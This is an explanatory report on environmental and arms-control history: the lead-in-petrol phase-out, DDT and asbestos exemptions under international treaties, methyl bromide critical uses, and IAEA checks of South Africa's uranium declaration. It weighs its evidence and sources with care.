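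The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement after 2018, and emissions fell. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 level. They suggested that early publicity and the response of Chinese officials and industry may explain the drop, and concluded that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay in ozone recovery. The foam made in those years will keep leaking, and nobody has publicly accounted for all the producers or for the part of the increase that did not come from eastern China.

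The protocol's reporting system missed all of this because it relies on what governments declare. Scientists noticed because they were already measuring the air for other reasons, and even then they took about five years to publish the finding. A similar gap has now appeared with HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that some chemical plants release as a by-product. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reports can explain. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members asked for more scientific analysis of HFC-23 and encouraged governments to share their measurements. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They put off a decision on stronger measures against illegal trade until the following year.

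## How was lead taken out of petrol, and why did it take so long?

Leaded petrol first went on sale in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in July 2021. Doctors warned about it almost from the start, and other ways to make the same fuel already existed. But the harm built up slowly and without obvious symptoms, and for forty years the companies that profited from lead paid for nearly all the research on it.

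### The 1925 decision

Early car engines were prone to "knock", which happens when some of the fuel ignites too soon. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors (GM) engineer whose team later developed CFCs, found that a little tetraethyl lead (TEL) raised the octane of petrol cheaply.

Midgley knew that alcohol worked too. In October 1921 he drove to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, argue that GM chose lead because alcohol would have been much less profitable. Price may also have mattered, since Midgley thought alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil set up a company to sell TEL and called it Ethyl, a name that left out the word "lead".

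That October, five workers at Standard Oil's TEL plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. The head of the US Public Health Service called a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Ethyl's defenders replied that nobody had shown that leaded petrol harmed motorists, and that critics should have to prove harm before the country gave up a useful product.

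Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers over seven months and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed in 1926, but the Public Health Service never did the research. The lack of any independent follow-up was a worse failure than the committee's verdict, which was defensible on the evidence it had because a seven-month study can hardly detect a poison that accumulates over years.

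### Forty years of industry science

GM, DuPont and Ethyl had paid for the laboratory of Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who became the main authority on lead. He compared workers who handled TEL with others at the same plant and found lead in both groups. He then found lead in farmers in a remote Mexican village too. Kehoe concluded that the body naturally contains lead and copes with it at low levels. But the workers who did not handle TEL had breathed the same factory air, and the farmers' food and utensils contained lead.

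In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, showed that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were merely common. Patterson's research required extremely clean samples, and he kept finding lead contamination everywhere. By studying Greenland ice and ancient human remains, he and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper and recommended publishing it so that others could refute it. Patterson later lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

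Herbert Needleman, a doctor, then looked for harm in children who did not seem ill. He collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, because teeth record past exposure better than blood does. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth had IQs about five points lower on average. Industry scientists attacked the study for years. Later investigations found errors in his analysis but no misconduct, and other researchers have since confirmed the link. Needleman co-wrote the history cited above, so its account of his opponents comes from one side of a bitter dispute.

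### Converters came first

The first large cut in petrol lead had already begun by 1979, to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required American carmakers to cut other exhaust pollutants sharply. GM chose to do this with catalytic converters, which use platinum to turn the pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted lead out of petrol. From July 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required all but the smallest petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel. New cars with converters had filler inlets too narrow for leaded-fuel nozzles.

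The EPA's medical staff wanted a separate rule based on health, because they feared that lead would return if somebody invented a converter that could tolerate it. The agency issued one in December 1973, during the oil crisis. The lead industry claimed in advertisements that unleaded petrol would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Ethyl and others sued and won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court ruled that the EPA could act to prevent harm before anyone had proved it. After further delays, the limits took effect in October 1979.

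Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, report that health limits on refineries accounted for about 36 per cent of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones whose catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel. The limits sped up a decline that converters had started, and kept more than half a million tons of lead out of the air.

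### Limits, credits and savings

The EPA tightened its limits in steps. At first the limits applied to the average lead content of all petrol, so a refinery could comply by making more unleaded fuel. From 1982 they applied only to leaded petrol.

| Date | Limit for most refineries | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 grams per gallon, averaged over all petrol; 0.5 a year later | Looser limits for small refineries |
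| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol | Refineries may trade credits |
| January 1985 | 1.1 grams | Refineries may also save credits for later |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams | Saving continues |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams | Refineries may use saved credits |
| January 1988 | 0.1 grams | None |
| January 1996 | Ban on lead in petrol for road vehicles | None |

According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, the 1982 rules were a surprise because President Reagan's White House had started reviewing the limits the year before, and everyone expected it to weaken them. But the government's disease-control agency published new evidence of harm, and several large refiners came to support the limits. They had already bought the equipment to make high-octane petrol with less lead, and did not want small competitors to keep their exemptions. Credit trading gave small refineries another way to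 comply.

In an invented example, a large refinery makes 100 million gallons of leaded petrol with 0.9 grams of lead per gallon, when the limit is 1.1. It is 20 million grams under the limit and can sell that amount as credits. A small refinery making 50 million gallons at 1.5 grams is 20 million grams over, and can comply by buying those credits. Together they average 1.1 grams. At a cent a gram, roughly the top of the usual price in the early years, the small refinery would pay 200,000 dollars instead of installing new equipment at once.

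By mid-1987 more than half of the lead that refiners used came through trades. Economists put the savings at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can't be more precise because the EPA never collected full price data. Refiners also banked 10.6 billion grams of credits in 1985, more than the EPA had predicted, to soften the drop to the 0.1-gram limit. Banking them cut refiners' costs by at least $225 million and took lead out of the air sooner.

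The credit trading scheme was harder to police than the EPA expected. About 600 petrol stations and other businesses started blending alcohol into leaded petrol, which diluted the lead and earned them credits to sell. Their reports contained many mistakes. Some sellers claimed credits for petrol that did not exist, and buyers could resell false credits several times before inspectors noticed. The agency began auditing refiners, and in 1987 it proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

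### What the 1985 analysis counted

In February 1985 the EPA's economists published the calculation behind the 0.1-gram limit. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, estimated these effects for 1986:

| Effect of the limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
| Less car maintenance and better fuel economy | 1,101 |
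| Less medical care and remedial teaching for children | 600 |
| Less of other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Extra refining cost | −608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |

Three-quarters of the estimated benefit depended on studies linking lead to blood pressure, which were so new that the EPA declined to rely on them. Without that portion, the net benefit was still about 1.3 billion dollars. Car owners alone would save more on spark plugs, exhausts and fuel than refiners would spend. The estimated benefit to children was probably much too low, because it left out the earnings that a child with a lower IQ would lose as an adult.

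Schwartz (1994), whose lead author had also led the EPA analysis, credits that analysis with moving the debate from whether to remove lead to how fast. That seems right, although the large refiners had accepted removing lead before the analysis appeared.

The EPA stopped short of a ban because lead also cushions the valves of older engines. Tests suggested that these engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams of lead a gallon, according to *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Refiners replaced the lost octane by processing the petrol further and adding other chemicals, such as MTBE. Like some substitutes for CFCs, MTBE later caused problems of its own, polluting groundwater in many states.

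### Did petrol lead cause the fall in blood lead?

Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in American petrol fell by 50 per cent, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Lead in Philadelphia's air fell from between 1.3 and 1.6 micrograms per cubic metre in 1977 to between 0.3 and 0.4 in 1980. By 1991 Americans' blood lead had fallen 77 per cent, according to NRDC, an environmental group that campaigned for the phase-out.

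Lead in petrol and lead in blood fell together, but that alone is weak evidence that one caused the other, especially as food companies were starting to drop lead solder from tins in the same period. Schwartz and colleagues therefore checked whether petrol lead changed before blood lead did and whether the two rose and fell together with the seasons. They also compared the national survey with separate records from Chicago, New York and Louisville, and concluded that petrol lead was a cause of lead in blood.

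An experiment in Italy gives more direct evidence. In the late 1970s refiners supplying the area around Turin switched to Australian lead, which has an unusual mix of isotopes. Researchers tracked that mix in local people's blood and estimated that petrol supplied roughly a quarter of the lead there. This is probably an underestimate, since it would miss older petrol lead already stored in soil and bones. The American figures would imply about three-quarters if nothing else had changed, which is probably too high because lead exposure from food tins was also falling. Neither the Italian nor the American evidence supports the general figure UN officials often give, that petrol accounted for 90 per cent of human exposure, though that may have been true in some cities.

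### The rest of the world

Japan and then the United States were the first to remove lead from petrol, and the European Union banned most leaded petrol in 2000. In 2002, at a UN summit in Johannesburg, governments, oil companies and campaign groups launched the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, led by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Counts of the countries still using leaded petrol at that time range from 82 (The LEAD Group, an Australian charity) to 117 (UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021). Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using it by the start of 2006.

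The partnership was voluntary and had no trade penalties like those of the Montreal Protocol. It ran workshops, advised refineries, tested people's blood and published maps that embarrassed the slower governments. EPA's *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2011), an evaluation by outside consultants, puts the cost of the lead campaign at about 6 million dollars over nine years and the extra cost to drivers at one or two US cents a litre. The evaluation assumed the campaign had worked, so it is weak evidence that the campaign caused the switch. Many of these countries would probably have switched eventually, since they imported cars designed for unleaded petrol. But a whole region switching within four years suggests that the campaign at least sped up the switch.

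Some sellers resisted the phase-out. Innospec, the main remaining manufacturer of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia, partly to protect its sales. In 2011 only six countries still used leaded petrol, and UNEP expected them to stop within a year or two. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped by 2016, Iraq and Yemen followed, and Algeria's petrol stations stopped selling leaded petrol in July 2021.

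### Where the 1.2 million comes from

UNEP announced that the end of leaded petrol would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and save 2.45 trillion dollars. Both figures come from a 2011 study by Thomas Hatfield and Peter Tsai of California State University. UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits* reports that they also estimated that children would have accounted for 125,000 of the deaths and that the phase-out had averted 58 million crimes.

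Researchers cannot count the deaths prevented by taking lead out of petrol, so they have to estimate them from how far blood lead fell, how much a given fall reduces the risk of dying, and how many people were affected. The second figure is the weakest, because most of the evidence compares people with more and less lead in their blood, who also differ in income, diet and smoking. A review for the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, found only two studies of adult deaths that came close to an experiment.

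American car racing was exempt from the ban on leaded petrol, and NASCAR, the main stock-car series, used it until 2007. *The social cost of leaded gasoline* (Hollingsworth and Rudik, 2019) found that leaded races raised the amount of lead in the air, the number of children with high blood lead and the death rate among elderly people. This makes it much more likely that lead from petrol kills adults, but it does not show how many it killed worldwide.

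The 1.2 million figure could be too high or too low. Hatfield told Taiwan's Environmental Information Center that the first results had seemed too high to everyone involved, until he and Tsai found independent support for them. WYSO (2023), an American radio station, reported that newer estimates of the heart deaths that lead from all sources still causes each year range from 1.57 million to 5.5 million, depending on the model. If the higher estimate is right, 1.2 million may be too low. UNEP's wording is also misleading, because the 2011 study measured the benefit of the whole global phase-out. Most of that phase-out had happened years before, so Algeria's decision can have added only a small part of the benefit.

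### Aircraft, soil and bones

Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel because many of their engines need very high octane. The usual grade is called "low lead" but may contain about 2.1 grams of lead a gallon, nearly twice the 1982 limit for cars. In October 2023 the EPA formally found that lead emissions from these aircraft endanger public health, which obliges it to regulate them. A federal law passed in 2024 aims to end leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. Until then, airports that sold the fuel in 2022 and take federal grants must keep it available unless they stock an approved unleaded replacement. California will ban sales from 2031.

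The Federal Aviation Administration approved one unleaded substitute for the whole piston fleet in 2022, but few airports sold it by 2025, and some owners complained that it damaged their paint. In the EU, companies have needed special permission to use TEL since 1 May 2025, although those that applied in time may continue while the European Commission decides. These permissions last only for a set period, but the EU has not fixed a final date for ending its use.

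The lead that cars have already spread will remain after these last uses end. Lead is an element, so unlike CFCs it never breaks down. It stays in the soil beside old main roads, where children pick it up on their hands and wind blows it into houses as dust. City authorities can dig out or cover the soil, one site at a time.

Lead also stays in people. It leaves the blood within weeks but can remain in bone for decades. *Lead Poisoning* (Lanphear, Navas-Acien and Bellinger, 2024) estimates that exposure has fallen by more than 95 per cent since the 1970s, yet people still carry 10 to 100 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Another study, summarised by JD Supra, a legal news site, estimated that more than half of Americans alive in 2015 had unsafe blood lead levels as children. Many are now reaching the age at which bones thin and release lead back into the blood.

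## Why do DDT and asbestos remain in use?

DDT and asbestos remain in use partly because international rules allow it. The treaty that restricts DDT lets governments spray it against disease-carrying insects and sets no end date. No global treaty bans asbestos, and the countries that sell it have blocked even a rule that would make exporters get consent before shipping it.

### What the bans on DDT allow

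The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects. Farmers sprayed it on crops, especially cotton, while health workers sprayed it on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after feeding. A light coating on a wall can work for six months or more. DDT also builds up in animal fat, and it thinned the eggshells of eagles and other birds of prey.

In June 1972 the EPA cancelled nearly all the remaining American uses of DDT. Farmers had already cut their use by more than four-fifths since 1959, partly because many pests had become resistant. The order did not cover public health uses or exports, and a factory in California kept making DDT for foreign buyers until 1982.

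The Stockholm Convention, in force since 2004, covers poisons that last for years and accumulate in living things. It lists most of them in an annex for elimination, but DDT in an annex for restriction. The BRS Conventions, the joint secretariat for this treaty and two related ones, explains that countries may make or use DDT only for public health, and only where they have no safer, effective and affordable alternative. UNEP says that a government must notify the secretariat, which enters its name in a register. The government must also report how much DDT it uses and why. The Stockholm Convention's *DDT Questionnaires* page set a deadline of 30 June 2026 for the 2024 and 2025 figures. But no committee has to approve an entry in the register or limit the amount.

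The World Health Organization (WHO) promoted indoor spraying until the early 1980s, when its interest faded. In September 2006 it recommended the method again, including in places where people catch malaria all year, with DDT among the approved insecticides. It later stressed that countries should also work to reduce their reliance on DDT.

India has been the only producer of DDT since China stopped in 2008, according to *Beyond DDT*, an opinion column in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*. A state-owned company, Hindustan Insecticides, makes it and exports some. A 2017 review in *Malaria Journal* by Henk van den Berg and colleagues found that world use fell by about 30 per cent between 2001 and 2014, to a little under 4,000 tonnes a year. India used most of that, and several southern African countries used much of the rest.

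Attempts to set an end date for DDT have failed. At the Stockholm Convention's fifth conference, in 2011, the African countries and India rejected any mention of a timetable, a result welcomed by Africa Fighting Malaria, a group that campaigns for DDT. Two years later India blocked a proposal to stop by 2020, according to The Pioneer, although India had initially set itself a deadline of 2024. The convention's members concluded in 2025 that some countries may still need DDT in very specific settings, and will review the matter again in 2027. The convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT* shows that a possible phase-out plan was on the experts' agenda in September 2026.

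### Did a ban cause malaria deaths?

The 1972 order banning DDT applied only to the United States, which had already eliminated malaria, and it allowed exports. India kept spraying throughout. The WHO had given up its worldwide malaria eradication campaign in 1969, and that campaign had never covered most of tropical Africa. These facts do not support the claim, often made by critics of the environmental movement, that banning DDT killed millions of people, mostly African children.

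Sri Lanka is a common example of the harm done by stopping DDT spraying. Reported malaria cases there fell from about 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. Although DDT was not banned, the government then stopped most spraying because it thought it had beaten the disease, and an epidemic at the end of the 1960s infected more than half a million people. Sri Lanka started using DDT again, but the mosquitoes were becoming resistant, and in the 1970s the country switched to malathion, another insecticide.

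Scientists found malaria mosquitoes resistant to DDT in Greece as early as 1951. Spraying crops speeds up resistance because it exposes far more mosquitoes than spraying walls does, so ending farm use probably kept DDT useful against malaria for longer. Resistance also limits the alternatives. Pyrethroids, the insecticides on most bed nets, act on the same part of an insect's nerves as DDT, and a mutation there can protect mosquitoes against both.

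Disapproval of DDT more plausibly cost lives indirectly. Aid agencies were reluctant to pay for it in the 1990s, and in 1996 South Africa replaced it with pyrethroids. A mosquito species that could survive pyrethroids, but not DDT, then returned. Reported malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000, when the government went back to DDT. Cases then fell steeply, but DDT was not the only reason, because the worst-hit province also adopted a better drug within a year. Decisions like South Africa's probably cost lives, but a death toll in the millions would require a worldwide ban on spraying DDT against malaria, which has never existed.

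### Asbestos and the American courts

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat and strengthen cement. Nearly all the asbestos sold today is chrysotile, or white asbestos. People who breathe in the fibres can develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, usually decades later. Iceland banned most uses in 1983, and the European Union completed its ban on chrysotile by 2005. About 70 countries now ban asbestos.

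In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phase-out of almost all asbestos products by 1997. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The law required the agency to choose the least burdensome way of reducing a risk to an acceptable level, and the judges found that the EPA had chosen a ban without properly weighing milder measures. They also objected to the cost. The EPA expected the rule to save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years for $450 million to $800 million, and the judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more people than some of the banned products.

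The ruling left most existing American uses legal for over thirty years. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile. The few uses left were mainly brake parts, gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. The rule immediately stopped imports of raw asbestos for diaphragms, but gave chlorine makers five to twelve years to convert their plants.

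The new rule was nearly undone, as the old one had been. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the court paused the lawsuits in February 2025 so that the Trump administration could study the rule, and that in June the EPA announced plans to reopen it. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reports that the agency dropped those plans a month later. Companies that have already paid to comply with a ban have less to gain from overturning it. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the chemical industry withdrew one of its three claims because companies were already complying with the requirement it had challenged.

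On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges to the rule, which unions and health groups had called too weak and industry had called too strict. The court found that none of the challengers had shown in time that the rule harmed any of their members, so none had the right to sue (Engelhardt 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The industry associations' opening brief did not identify their members. In the blog post *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, Gelman (2026), a lawyer for injured workers, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under this law to survive an appeal.

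The court never decided whether the ban was lawful. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* compares the possible effect of that decision to the effect of the 1991 ruling. The chrysotile rule stands for now, but the EPA can expect a hostile court if it tries to regulate the asbestos still in old buildings.

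### The countries that sell it

The world mined about 1.3 million tonnes of asbestos in 2023, by the US Geological Survey's estimate, down from nearly 5 million in the late 1970s. Russia produced about half, and Kazakhstan, China and Brazil produced most of the rest. Much of the asbestos goes into cheap cement roofing in Asia, and India is the largest importer.

The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, would not stop this trade even if it covered chrysotile, because it lets each importing country decide whether to accept a listed chemical and requires exporters to respect that decision. The treaty's scientific committee first recommended listing chrysotile about twenty years ago. The members agree that it meets every criterion, but according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), they have never reached the consensus needed to list it.

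A single country can block a listing under the Rotterdam Convention. In 2011 the countries that objected to listing chrysotile asbestos included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). Canada's last asbestos mines stopped work at about that time, and in 2012 its government said that it would no longer object, which suggests that its objection had more to do with its mines than with the science. At a later meeting the objectors were Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*.

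Defenders of chrysotile argue that it is less dangerous than blue and brown asbestos, and that workers can handle it safely once it is bound into cement. They are probably right that it causes less mesothelioma for the same exposure. But the WHO holds that every type causes cancer, and builders who cut roofing sheets without masks are not working under the conditions the industry has in mind. In any case, listing chrysotile would only inform importing countries and let them refuse it.

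In 2023 some members proposed a new annex for chemicals that meet the criteria but cannot get consensus. The annex would have bound only the countries that ratified it. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. Members again failed to agree on listing chrysotile in 2025.

A ban on new asbestos also leaves the old material in place. The European Commission counts more than 220 million building units in the EU that date from before the bans, many of which probably contain asbestos. Sealing it is often better than removing it, because careless removal releases the fibres. Poland aims to remove all of its asbestos by 2032. Gelman points out that the 2024 US rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings. Late that year, the EPA concluded that this old material also poses an unreasonable risk, so the agency must write rules for it.

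### Why some exemptions shrink

An exemption from a ban can be temporary. The Montreal Protocol exempted CFC uses as essential only if they were necessary for health or safety and had no feasible substitute. The main one was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to push out the drug. Governments requested a quantity for each coming year, the protocol's technical panel assessed the request, and the members decided on it by vote or consensus. Inhalers used several thousand tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1990s and none by the mid-2010s. After 2008, American pharmacies could no longer sell the cheap CFC versions of the most common inhaler, and the average patient's share of the cost almost doubled.

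Methyl bromide had a similar exemption. This gas kills pests in soil and stored goods, and it also destroys ozone. The protocol set its end for 2005 in richer countries and 2015 in developing ones, except for "critical uses". A government had to show that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative, that losing the gas would seriously disrupt their market, and that existing stocks could not meet the need. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, American users applied to the agency every year, and each round took up to three years. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the technical panel, records the amounts:

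| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2017 | 341 | 290 |
| 2020 | 111 | 89 |
| 2022 | 44 | 44 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 (recommended) |

In the early years the members approved 80 to 86 per cent of what countries asked for, so refusals explain only a small part of the fall. Countries mostly asked for less each time. They had to plan for the end of each use and report on their search for alternatives, which made it awkward to keep requesting the same amount. The test for existing stocks was weaker, and the United States got approval for 9,553 tonnes in 2005, when American companies held 9,974 tonnes in storage.

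The request for 2025 came from strawberry growers on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where the provincial government bans the main replacement chemicals to protect groundwater. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that no country made a request in 2026.

The protocol also exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods just before shipment, with no limit or end date. Countries used about 8,000 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, slightly more than the year before. TEAP considers several alternatives at least as effective for pre-shipment treatment, but their availability has not ended the use. The loose rules also encourage countries to classify uses broadly as quarantine. The United States is the only country that classifies soil fumigation in plant nurseries this way, while other countries had to end the practice or justify it as a critical use.

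New Zealand cut its quarantine use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 without a treaty deadline, after stricter emission limits made the gas more expensive to use. Exporters switched to another fumigant, phosphine, or stripped the bark from logs. Part of the drop, however, is fumigation that moved to India, where some cargo is now treated on arrival.

| Exemption | Who decides the amount | When it ends |
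|---|---|---|
| CFCs for inhalers | All members, on request | After the approved period, unless renewed |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | All members, on request | After the approved period, unless renewed |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | Each country | No date |
| DDT against disease-carrying insects | Each country | No date, but regular reviews |

The most important difference is that DDT use continues unless the members agree to end it, whereas a critical use stopped unless they agreed to renew it. A country that wanted to extend a critical use had to persuade the others, but India only had to object to keep DDT in use. Requiring consensus favors countries that want to keep the current rules, including asbestos exporters under the Rotterdam Convention.

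Time limits do not always hold, either. When the Stockholm members agreed in 2025 to eliminate chlorpyrifos, another insecticide, they included a long list of exemptions, each with an expiry date. At the same meeting they reopened an earlier ban, on a plastics additive called UV-328, to add an exemption for the aircraft industry. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they had never done this before and that many delegates insisted it must not set a precedent.

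An annual limit might have reduced DDT use faster, but it could also have delayed a return to DDT if mosquitoes became resistant to its replacement, a risk that the limits on inhalers and strawberries did not carry. When mosquitoes in South Africa became resistant, the government could return to DDT without asking permission. A critical-use application, which took up to three years, would have been far too slow.

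## How can inspectors know that dismantlement is complete?

A country that claims to have destroyed all its nuclear or chemical weapons may be hiding some, so inspectors check its declaration for correctness (whether the state has what it listed) and completeness (whether it left anything out). In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series by the American government laboratory PNNL, former IAEA inspectors recall settling on the two words in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's head. They had debated whether correctness already implied completeness, and decided that it did not.

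Inspectors can check that a state's declaration is correct by counting, weighing and sampling the items it lists. Checking that it is complete is harder because they have no list of undeclared items. They can search for undeclared buildings, or calculate how much material the state must have made and compare that with what it has shown them. The IAEA did both in South Africa after its members asked in September 1991 for a report on whether the country's declaration was complete.

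### The uranium balance

Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235. An enrichment plant splits it into a small amount of uranium with more of that isotope and a large amount with less, known as tails. The same amount of uranium-235 must come out as goes in, so anyone who knows how much was in the feed and how much is in the tails can work out how much went into the product.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the environmental group NRDC, did this for the Y Plant, which made all of South Africa's HEU. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, starts from two equations:

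*F* = *H* + *L* + *T*

0.00711 × *F* = *h* × *H* + *l* × *L* + *t* × *T*

*F*, *H*, *L* and *T* are the weights of the natural uranium feed, the HEU, the low-enriched uranium and the tails. The lowercase letters are the shares of uranium-235 in each. About 99 per cent of the feed came out as tails, so *F* and *T* are nearly equal, and the uranium-235 in the enriched products is roughly (0.00711 − *t*) × *T*.

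South Africa had 370,643 kilograms of tails, which it estimated contained 0.456 per cent uranium-235 on average. That is 0.255 percentage points below the 0.711 per cent in natural uranium, a difference of 945 kilograms of uranium-235.

The weak point is the 0.456. The plant's operators had measured the enriched uranium precisely but paid little attention to the tails, which had almost no value. They had filled each storage cylinder in five or six layers without mixing them, and the share of uranium-235 had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the plant's life. The AEC, which had made the uranium, put the standard deviation of the average at 0.071 percentage points, or 15.6 per cent of the estimate. The same calculation gives very different answers within that margin:

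| True average in the tails | Uranium-235 in the enriched products |
|---|---|
| 0.314 per cent (two standard deviations low) | 1,471 kg |
| 0.385 per cent | 1,208 kg |
| 0.456 per cent (the estimate) | 945 kg |
| 0.527 per cent | 682 kg |
| 0.598 per cent (two standard deviations high) | 419 kg |

The uncertainty at two standard deviations is therefore 526 kilograms either way. (Cochran's paper prints 256 in two places, but 526 fits its data.) The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU as roughly enough for a bomb, so the margin of error was about 21 bombs' worth. The 15.6 per cent error in the tails has a large effect because the calculation depends on the small gap between 0.711 and 0.456. The error amounts to 0.071, which is 28 per cent of that gap.

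Not all of the 945 kilograms went into weapons uranium. Cochran set aside about 37,000 kilograms of tails from start-up periods, before the plant had produced any HEU, and another 39,000 from making reactor fuel. The remaining tails implied 758 kilograms of uranium-235 in the HEU for weapons, plus or minus 526. An earlier draft, *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran 1993), assumed a shorter start-up and a longer period of making reactor fuel. Correcting each assumption changed the estimate by roughly 50 kilograms, in opposite directions, so mistakes about the plant's history mattered much less than the poor measurement of its waste.

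South Africa has never published how much HEU it declared, but the AEC disclosed that the 526 kilograms was more than five times the actual discrepancy between the calculated amount and the amount in its stores. Cochran deduced that the discrepancy was below 105 kilograms, and probably above 88, since the AEC would otherwise have said "more than six times". That would be enough for about two bombs of the South African type. The AEC said the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. Cochran replied that better measurements could just as easily widen the gap as close it.

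### Fifteen years of records

Inspectors could not settle the matter by measuring the tails alone, so they turned to the plant's records. IAEA safeguards agreements require a country to keep records for only five years, but South Africa still had many dating back to the mid-1970s. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the team rejected the first operating records it was offered as insufficient. The team also obtained the accounts of both enrichment plants, the history of uranium imports, and the Y Plant's electricity consumption since 1980. The inspectors sampled these records at random and closely studied the periods when output had risen or fallen.

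A government that wanted to hide uranium could have forged the records, so the inspectors took samples of the paper and ink to laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's. All the laboratories dated the samples to the right years. One inspector told PNNL that he never doubted the records, because he came to recognise the habits of the people who had filled them in. He and his colleagues reconstructed fifteen years of operations with hand calculators.

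The 1992 report still found "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances of both plants. Over the next year the team made four more visits and re-examined the periods when the Y Plant was shut and the records of HEU recovered from its equipment after it closed, and the discrepancy shrank substantially. The inspectors also checked whether the plant could have made more HEU than South Africa had declared. This check was valuable because it did not rely on the badly measured cylinders. They worked out the plant's condition day by day from the number of separating units running, the feed rate and analyses of what went in and came out. Technical reports described how chemical losses peculiar to the plant's gas mixture had reduced its output.

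The second, larger plant, which made fuel for power stations, had a discrepancy with an innocent cause. In *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), three IAEA officials explain that the accounts for one period used inaccurate standard values for the tails, while the operating logs showed that much more uranium-235 had gone into storage. Samples from the cylinders agreed with the logs, and the discrepancy essentially disappeared once the inspectors corrected the accounts.

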